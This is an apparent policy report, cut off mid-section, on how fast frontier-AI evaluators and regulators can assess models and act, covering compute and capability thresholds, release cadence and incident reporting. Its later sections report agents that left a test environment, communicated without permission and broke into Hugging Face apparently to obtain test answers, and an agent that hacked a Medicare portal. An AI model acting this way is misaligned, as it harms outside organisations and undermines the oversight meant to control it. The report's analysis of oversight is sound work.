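# From warning to decision: how fast independent evaluators can assess a frontier AI model and what they can do about its deployment

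## Who evaluates frontier models, and what the clock measures

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose abilities match or come close to the best any developer has achieved. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at one year behind the state of the art. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, build these models, mostly for ordinary work like programming and research. Some of the same skills can be dangerous, since a model that helps an engineer find a flaw in a bank's software can also help a thief find it. Governments and private groups therefore test frontier models for such abilities, often before the public can use them. Someone then has to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what restrictions. Even a correct warning may change little if it comes after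 millions of people have begun to use the model, or after its developer has replaced it.

By contrast, the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on a "model with systemic risk", its category for the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes that a model belongs there once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Anyone with the training records can check whether a model crosses this compute threshold before testing it, but training compute tracks ability only loosely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train, just under the threshold. That model scores about 150 on Epoch's capabilities index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which by a more speculative estimate took nearly seven times as much computation. A capability threshold avoids this problem because it is based on what a model can do, usually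 as defined in a developer's own safety framework or by a benchmark score, but it requires someone to measure the model's abilities.

### What evaluators test and what developers decide

Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model has abilities that could lead to serious harm. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the method. Evaluators begin with a pathway to harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure by someone with little experience. They work out which abilities would remove an obstacle on that path, then build tasks that measure those abilities. In one common kind of cyber task, the model gets software tools and has to find a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. Other evaluations test whether a model can help with chemical and biological weapons or carry out long chains of actions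 without a human.

A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools, fine-tuning (extra training on a narrow task) or scaffolding (software that lets a model work through many steps). How much of this evaluators can do depends on the access the developer gives them. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also includes the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and activations (the values the network computes as it runs).

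Safeguards, such as refusals, classifiers that screen requests, and customer vetting, keep users from accessing a model's dangerous abilities. Evaluators test these separately, since a very capable model with strong safeguards may be safer to release than a weaker one with none. The institute judged the science too young for its tests to certify a model as safe, and presented its results as a snapshot to help others decide.

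Developers decide whether to release, limit, hold or withdraw a model. They make this decision at several points, and their options differ at each.

The developer's own staff use the model first. Brundage and colleagues point out that harm can arise even if the model never reaches an outside customer, for instance through theft or failures inside the company. Pre-deployment evaluation, meaning testing before customers or the public get the model, can easily miss this internal use if it is timed to the launch.

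The developer may next release the model to vetted partners, the first step of a staged release in which wider groups get access later. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to approved security partners. R&D World (2026) reports that there were roughly 50, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, and that OpenAI placed similar limits on GPT-5.5-Cyber and its life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind. Limited release gives defenders time to fix the flaws the model finds, and the developer can quickly cut off a short list of known users. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 treats this step as a separate point for review. It asks developers to voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners.

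At public release, anyone can use the model through an app or a programming interface, but it still runs on computers that the developer controls or rents. The developer can tighten safeguards or switch the model off, though by then customers may depend on it. If the developer releases the weights, people can download the model, run it on their own machines and train the refusals out of it, and nobody can recall the copies. Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek all released model weights within about three weeks in April 2026. A warning that arrives the day after such a release can still help defenders prepare, but it comes too late for anyone to meaningfully restrict the model.

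### The bodies that evaluate

The AI Office, part of the European Commission and funded by the EU budget, supervises general-purpose AI models. It is the only one of the five bodies here with statutory powers over developers, and those powers have been enforceable since August 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It reports funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. In July 2026 the government announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) stresses that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. In autumn 2026 it lost early access for 17 days after the White House asked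 American developers to hold new models back.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federally funded unit of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. A June 2026 discussion draft of a federal law would have CAISI license private evaluators, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). CAISI cannot block a release by itself, although the US government suspended two Anthropic models for 18 days in June 2026.

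METR is a non-profit research group in California, funded mainly by donations. It is best known for measuring the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long they take humans. It cannot compel developers to do anything, so it tests what they agree to show it.

Apollo Research is a British firm that specialises in testing whether models deceive their developers or pursue goals of their own. It started out on philanthropic grants, and it too works by agreement. Staff of both Apollo and METR helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for much deeper access for outside auditors. They know the obstacles to access at first hand, and they would also benefit if those obstacles were removed.

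None of these arrangements lets the evaluator decide what to do about the findings. Normally the evaluator reports them, and the developer, or a regulator where one has the power, makes that decision. Kalkar and colleagues find that frontier companies also largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to that of an employee. This may improve the evidence a good deal, but the developer or regulator would still make the decision.

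Governments without a relevant statute must rely on persuasion. In October 2026, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026), but the decision remained with the developers. The American position is less clear. In July 2026, a White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. But the same CNBC story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites two people familiar with the matter who said that officials were dictating which companies and agencies could use the newest models. Developers may therefore have little choice in practice, even if the decision is formally theirs.

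### Six parts of the time to decision

The time to decision runs from a capability signal to a decision, binding or voluntary, to release, limit, hold or withdraw the model. A capability signal is any evidence that a model may have a dangerous ability, or that its safeguards may fail to contain one. It may be a test result, an incident, a notice from the developer or a report from outside. The interval has six parts:

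1. The signal reaches the evaluator. A developer may have known about a worrying result for weeks before anyone outside hears of it.
2. The evaluator gets access, which means agreeing terms, passing security checks and receiving a working version of the model with suitable permissions.
3. Testing follows, including elicitation and any repeat runs.
4. The evaluator interprets the results, comparing them with a threshold and ruling out faults in the tests themselves.
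5. If a public authority wants to restrict the model, it has to establish that the law allows this and that the evidence is strong enough. A developer acting voluntarily can skip most of this part.
6. The developer or the authority decides. Where the law provides for it, an authority may choose an interim measure, a temporary order made on grounds of urgency before it has fully decided the case.

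These parts overlap, so the total is usually shorter than their sum. Work done before any signal exists saves the most time. The AI Security Institute designs its evaluations and drafts the form of its reports before it receives the model, leaving only the final prompts and settings until it has access. It has also considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are earlier versions close to the one the developer will release. Testing could then start sooner, but the results might not carry over to the released model.

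Evaluators can begin interpreting the first automated results while slower tests are still running, and interpretation goes faster if they have decided in advance which scores would cross a threshold. Lawyers can prepare the legal case alongside the tests. If the legal work takes two weeks and the tests take three, the legal work adds almost no time, provided someone notifies the lawyers on the first day. Other steps must happen in order. Outside evaluators need access before they can test an unreleased model, and an authority can hardly finish justifying a restriction before it knows the test results.

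The evaluation window is the period in which an outside evaluator can use a model before its release or before a decision is due. When the developer has already set a launch date, the window is the time between the start of access and that date. A delay in granting access then shortens testing unless the developer postpones the launch.

### How quickly the next model arrives

Developers replace their models much faster than they did when UK AISI began work. R&D World cites an unnamed tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in the first months of 2026, against about 170 days in 2023. Release dates collected by Epoch AI make the newer figure plausible. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026, GPT-5.4 on 5 March and GPT-5.5 on 23 April, with gaps of 56, 28 and 49 days and a median of 49. At Anthropic, 70 days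 passed between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 42 between 4.7 and 4.8, and 12 between 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.

Counting releases probably overstates the burden, because many releases are only small improvements. GPT-5.4 scores 156 on Epoch's index and GPT-5.5 scores 159, with uncertainty ranges that overlap widely. A light check might be enough for some new versions. How long the top model keeps its lead is a steadier measure, and that time has also shrunk. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

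Either pace is difficult for an evaluator whose most thorough tests take several weeks. Results also become outdated, and Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version tested and that an updated model needs a new review. Findings of dangerous capability probably remain valid after an update more often than reassuring ones do. If one version could help to build a weapon, its more capable successor very likely can too, whereas a reassuring result is little evidence about the next model. An update may also make safeguards stronger or weaker.

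Some new laws set a much slower schedule. Illinois will require annual third-party audits of large frontier developers from 2028. At one release every 49 days, about seven models would appear between audits. Auditors can still examine how a company assesses catastrophic risks in general, but an annual audit cannot serve as the check on a particular launch.

Evaluators also have to watch more than one developer. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, counted six labs with a model above 50 on its Intelligence Index, where the highest score was 60. If each of the six released a model every 49 days, a new one would arrive about every eight days. An evaluator that spent three weeks on each would have two or three evaluations running at any time.

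## Setting thresholds and keeping them up to date

A new frontier model arrives every week or so, and evaluators cannot test each one thoroughly, so they need a rule for choosing which models to focus on. The same rule often determines when a developer must do more, such as strengthen its safeguards or notify a regulator. The EU's rule is based on the amount of computation used in training. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind base theirs on dangerous abilities, which each company describes in a safety framework, its published policy on handling catastrophic risks. The US government uses a secret test of hacking ability. Models improve fast enough to make any of these rules outdated within a year or two, so it matters who can revise them and how quickly.

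### The EU's compute threshold

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a model with systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Commission can judge from benchmarks and other technical evidence. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have these capabilities, and a developer that disagrees has to show that its model is an exception.

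The AI Act's 10^25 threshold dates from 2023. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass it in the months after April 2026, and noted that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. An internal Commission note from February did list a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act in July but did not change the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026 and marks the omnibus's changes, has no change marked at the threshold. It was still 10^25 when enforcement began a week later.

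The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) requires it to adopt a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. It must first consult experts from every member state, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI* sets out. After adopting the act, it notifies Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the national governments sit. *Article 97* gives them three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. An objection from either stops the act. If both announce early that they will not object, it can take effect sooner. This final stage therefore normally takes three to six months, but the AI Act does not limit how long the Commission may spend drafting beforehand.

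It isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. Article 51(3) mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to revisit it. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given ability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But more efficient hardware lets many more developers pass 10^25, some of them with models well behind the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which tends to favour raising the threshold. But if the concern is that a model could help someone build a weapon, the best model of 2024 remains just as dangerous after newer models overtake it.

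The Commission has a quicker route for individual models, with no objection period for Parliament and the Council. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it can designate a model as having systemic risk either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office. The Commission weighs the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. This route suits models like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which matches GPT-5 but falls just under the threshold.

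Designation has its own weaknesses. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the conditions, or of learning that it will. If a model stays below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission may have to identify it without a notification and gather its own evidence, and Article 52 sets no deadline for its decision. The developer can ask for a reassessment only after six months and with new reasons, so a mistaken designation lasts at least that long. The Commission may also update the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act, but according to LexisNexis, the February note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk.

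### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

A company's framework typically describes an ability, such as seriously helping a person with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards that a model with that ability needs before release. Anthropic ties its safeguards to numbered AI Safety Levels, OpenAI distinguishes "High" from "Critical" capability, and Google DeepMind uses the term "critical capability levels".

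The companies can rewrite these documents themselves, without a regulator's approval. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

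Developers have revised their safety policies often. Anthropic changed its policy in March and May 2025 and issued a third version in February 2026. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind revised its own in February and September 2025. Some changes made the rules stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, and Google DeepMind added one for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. But OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's third version dropped an earlier promise to hold back a model until the required safeguards were ready, whatever competitors did.

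A company can also keep a threshold the same but change the safeguards it triggers. In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic first applied its third safety level to a new model, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since it is extremely hard for a company to defend against its own senior engineers. Still, the timing shows that a developer can quickly change its own rule when a launch is near.

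*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, taken largely from industries like aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The study also found that companies had weakened some commitments over time without a change log or a clear justification. AI companies were likely to score badly because they have decades less practice than the aviation industry, and the scores measure their documents rather than their conduct. But an outside evaluator needs a precise document to compare a test result with a threshold.

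Companies have sometimes treated a threshold as reached when the evidence was unclear. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 gave dangerous help with weapons but could not rule it out, so it released the model under its third safety level in May 2025. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology on similar grounds. This saves time because companies apply the safeguards while the evidence is still being debated.

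Smaller choices inside the tests can have the same effect. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that when OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model was able to do any dangerous task it declined. Counting refusals as failures would have made the model look less capable. Martino Lena argues that developers are not required to disclose that such decisions are choices.

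These private thresholds now carry some legal weight. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, must give the AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation, as Stelling and colleagues explain. Developers must also publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. This partly fixes the problem of missing change logs, but developers can still lower their thresholds or make commitments too vague to be easily violated.

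### The classified American benchmark

President Trump's June 2026 order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a category called the "covered frontier model" without defining it. The order directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities and to determine the score at which a model falls into the category. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets that score after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, among others.

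The agencies had until 1 August to complete the framework, and on 3 August the White House confirmed that it was done. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both the benchmarks and the thresholds were classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the government asks for early access. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

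On paper this is the easiest official threshold to update. The order requires agencies to "maintain" the benchmark and sets no objection period, public consultation or review schedule, so the NSA's director could probably change it within days. But outsiders cannot tell whether it has changed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearance, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the work while the agencies keep the final decision. This would add time, though perhaps not much, because these centres already have the contracts, staff and secure buildings.

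Secrecy also keeps developers from training models on the test questions and attackers from learning which skills the government considers decisive. A reviewer with security clearance would preserve these benefits and give some protection against a bad benchmark. The order's scope would still be narrow, because it would not cover a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking.

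### How far models move during an update

Delays matter more when models improve quickly, and METR's work can be used to estimate roughly how much. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time of the time horizon at about 3.6 months in November 2026. If that pace holds, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months.

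One doubling every 3.6 months is about 0.28 doublings a month. Multiplying that rate by the delay before a new rule applies gives the number of doublings that will happen in the meantime, which is the margin the threshold needs. Officials have to start the update when models are still that many doublings below the level they want to catch. Suppose, for illustration, that they consider a model dangerous once it can complete 40-hour tasks.

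| Time needed to change the rule | Doublings | Growth in task length | When to start, if the danger level is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 business days | 0.26 | 1.2 times | 34 hours |
| 3 months (the EU's normal objection period) | 0.83 | 1.8 times | 22 hours |
| 6 months (the extended objection period) | 1.67 | 3.2 times | 13 hours |
| 12 months | 3.33 | 10 times | 4 hours |

An authority that can act within four weeks needs almost no margin, but one that takes a year has to start when models reach a tenth of the capability level it is worried about. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours in late 2025, so nearly every frontier model would now exceed a four-hour threshold, and it would no longer help anyone choose between them.

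The margins in the table are slightly too small, because models improve in jumps. If a developer released a model every 49 days, each would be about 1.4 times better than the last on this measure, so one model might fall just below the alarm and the next well above it. Allowing for a jump of that size raises the six-month margin from 3.2 to about 4.3 and lowers the starting point from 13 hours to 9.

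The past trend behind the 3.6-month figure looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take on the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, a shift that large equals about four months of warning, so a safety margin should cover measurement error as well as delay.

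Projecting the trend forward is riskier. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical analysis of an earlier version of the data, found that four reasonable curves fit the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. Its standard exponential curve had a doubling time of about 4.3 months. Using a doubling time of 3.6 or 4.3 months makes little difference over six months, with growth of 3.2 or 2.6 times. Over a year the difference is larger, with growth of 10 or 7 times, and growth may not be exponential.

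*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) illustrates how hard this is in practice. In January 2026 Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 was released and its time horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. Yet in November the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, close to the original guess. The two sets of tasks differ, so the match may be partly luck. But the March estimate had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and a regulator who reset a threshold because of it might have regretted doing so.

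The growth rate can also change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a METR assessment that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was doing more of the research. If the doubling time halved to 1.8 months, a six-month delay would need the same tenfold margin that a one-year delay needs now.

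Finally, the trend comes from a narrow set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the clearest speed-up in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily train on the result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's measure with data on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation puts the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time at 26.7 hours in September 2026. The internal figures work out at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. The comparison mixes different kinds of task, and some of the internal ones may have been impossible, but these problems alone probably don't explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

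For a threshold about hacking, METR's trend is probably still a reasonable guide, since an attack on a test system either works or it doesn't. It is a much weaker guide for biology, where a model's advice may look right and then fail in a laboratory. An authority that needs a margin for biological risk should measure the growth rate on biological tasks. The Commission also can't use the trend to adjust the 10^25 threshold, because the length of a task has no fixed relation to the computation used in training.

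### When a benchmark saturates

A capability threshold needs a test that can distinguish between models near that threshold. Tests lose this ability as scores approach the maximum, which researchers call saturation. FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of extremely hard mathematics problems, shows how fast this can happen. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

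By a rough calculation, the benchmark was informative for only about nine months. A score of 5% means odds of about 1 to 19 that the model solves a given problem, and 97.6% means odds of about 41 to 1. The odds therefore rose by a factor of nearly 800 in 14 months, doubling about every month and a half. If the pace was steady, the best model went from 10% to 90% in about nine months. Outside that range, nearly every model fails or nearly every model passes, so a regulator would have learned little from the score. With an objection period of up to six months, a legal threshold based on such a benchmark could easily enter into force when the benchmark was almost useless.

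Tests closer to the thresholds than FrontierMath, which has nothing to do with weapons, have run into the same problem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. Writing longer tasks is slow and expensive, partly because someone has to find out how long they take a human. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had a measured human time, and the rest relied on estimates. METR introduced harder tasks in November that have extended the range, though presumably only for a while.

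When a test saturates, evaluators mainly lose the ability to rule out dangerous skills. If a model scores 30% on a good test of such a skill, they have some reason to think the skill is limited. When every new model scores 98%, they can no longer use the test to rule anything out or to tell a model slightly above the threshold from one far above it. The developer then has to treat the threshold as reached, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, or rely on expert judgement until someone builds a harder test. An authority should therefore have a replacement ready before the old test saturates. It could sensibly start work when the best model scores 50%, which at FrontierMath's pace would leave four to five months before the best model reaches 90%.

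### Ways to shorten the delay

The easiest remedy is to set an early-warning threshold some distance below the real one. Stelling and colleagues recommend such a safety margin because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Google DeepMind already uses alert thresholds. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The company took this as a sign that a later version might reach the critical level within months, and brought forward its work on safeguards. An alert gives evaluators and lawyers time to prepare without requiring anyone to change the rule. The drawback is false alarms, which increase with the margin. An alert set one doubling below the danger level gives 3.6 months of warning at the current pace, while one set three doublings below would flag many harmless models.

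Scheduled reviews reduce the risk that nobody gets round to an update. For about two years, the Commission has been free to adjust its threshold and hasn't done so. But a fixed schedule also adds delay, since a threshold may become outdated the day after a review. An annual review followed by a six-month procedure could take 18 months to correct a mistake, during which task length would grow by a factor of 32. A quarterly review followed by a 20-business-day procedure would limit that growth to a factor of about 2.1. If reviews have to be rare, an authority can add a trigger for an extra one, such as a saturated benchmark or a model that reaches the alert level.

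Lawmakers can also put the principle in the statute and leave the numbers to a technical annex that an expert body may change. The EU already follows this pattern with delegated acts and Annex XIII, but delegation doesn't guarantee speed, because the Commission still has to choose to act and Parliament and the Council then have months to object. Order 14409 delegates much further, to one official with no waiting period, but at the expense of public scrutiny. A middle course seems possible, in which the expert body publishes its method and gives a few weeks' notice of changes, and independent experts check that it has followed the method.

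Developers have a reasonable objection to thresholds that can change quickly. Bertuzzi describes the EU's threshold as a test of whether the law can adapt while staying predictable. A company plans a large training run months ahead and budgets for the duties that come with it. If the threshold drops halfway through, the company may owe risk assessments and security measures that it has no staff for, and face fines if it falls short. Smaller developers, with fewer lawyers, would probably suffer most. Officials who can change a rule quickly can also change it for bad reasons, such as to hurt a company that has annoyed the government.

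The case for notice and a stable threshold depends on what crossing the threshold leads to. If it leads only to a test or a request for information, a surprise does the developer relatively little harm, and the authority should be able to change the threshold within weeks. If it leads to fines or limits on a release, the case is much stronger. The EU attaches many duties to a single number, which makes the number slow to change and errors in it serious. It could reduce the conflict between stability and quick updates by applying a new compute threshold only to training runs that begin after a set date, and by individually designating any model that looks dangerous in the meantime. A fixed number also gives developers less certainty than it may seem, because the Commission can already designate a model at any level of compute.

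## How a warning reaches the evaluator

A developer is usually the first to see signs that its model has crossed a threshold. Of the five bodies covered here, only the AI Office receives legally required notices, and the other four depend on what developers agree to tell them. Warnings also come from scientists, customers, employees and victims, who may speak up sooner but usually know less.

### What developers must report in the EU

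Article 52 of the AI Act requires developers to give notice of a large model. The other deadlines below come from the Code of Practice, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and apply only to developers who have signed the Code.

| What the developer reports | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| A model that meets the systemic-risk conditions | 2 weeks | The model meets them, or the developer learns that it will |
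| Model report | Day of release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | The model goes on the EU market |
| Updated model report | 5 business days | The company approves the update |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The developer learns that its model was involved |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| Death of a person | 10 days | The same |
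| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same |

The Article 52 notice can arrive long before release. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page explains that developers allocate computing power for a large training run in advance, so they know before training ends that a model will pass 10^25 operations. The notice is reliable, since a company can hardly be wrong about how much computation it has booked, but it mainly helps evaluators plan their year.

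The model report is much more informative. It contains the developer's test results, samples of the model's outputs, any reports from outside evaluators and the reasons for judging the risks acceptable. But if it arrives on release day, the AI Office has no time to act on it before the release. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim report first, which must justify the release but can leave out the test results. The full report may then come three weeks after release, which is nearly half the typical seven-week gap between a leading lab's frontier models.

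Developers must also update the report if something seriously undermines their case for release, such as a near miss or a new way of using the model. They have a "reasonable" time to do so, and the five business days start only once the developer has approved the updated report. A slow internal review can therefore delay the warning for weeks. When the developer itself changes the model, however, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

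Incident reports have the shortest deadlines. The initial report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the developer has done about it. The analysis of causes can follow. Updates are due at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. Developers who haven't signed the Code must still report serious incidents "without undue delay" under the Act, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) points out that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report.

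The AI Office has received formal reports on some incidents but not others. In September 2026, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about a May incident in which thousands of its agents allegedly took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The same month, the Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office still knew about that incident and was in contact with the company.

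### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Agents left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible, and the public model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

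OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first signs to late May, when an internal team saw agents communicating without permission and using internet access they shouldn't have had. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July the security team opened an incident over a related outage, fixed part of the problem and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response didn't know how the agents had been communicating, so the May warning hadn't reached the right people even inside the company.

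The agents got into Hugging Face's systems over the following week. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). On 19 July, a new alert at OpenAI led its staff to the agents, and the next day they linked the agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) named its own models as the source in a post on 21 July.

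OpenAI went public one day after making the connection, within the Code's five-day limit for reporting a cybersecurity breach, but about eight weeks after the first signs. Because the deadline starts when the developer understands what happened, it doesn't push the developer to understand sooner. OpenAI later conceded that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

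*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. The post was quick, but OpenAI chose what to include. The AI Office later decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their summer incidents were insufficient, and sent both companies formal requests for information. The requests became public on 14 October, twelve weeks after OpenAI's post, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. The request to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

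Lawyers still disagree about whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that it did, but that future incidents may fall outside the rule. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that other lawyers contest the Act's reach. One likely difficulty is that many of the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and the main model in this incident was never meant to be sold.

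### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates what followed, using documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing a very large number of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office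 and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

The warning therefore took 92 days to reach the institute. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, at least 29 more before it told the agency, and the last nine inside the Australian government. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). A rule like the EU's five-day limit would have required notice by 17 August, 24 days before the email, but it would not have shortened the first 54 days. The last nine days were the easiest to avoid, since a phone call to a named contact at the institute would have removed most of them.

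OpenAI has since tried to speed up detection with new rules. Staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and work pauses automatically if the problem isn't resolved, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. The rules could save weeks in cases like these two, but they don't by themselves get the warning to anyone outside the company.

### Warnings that stay with the developer

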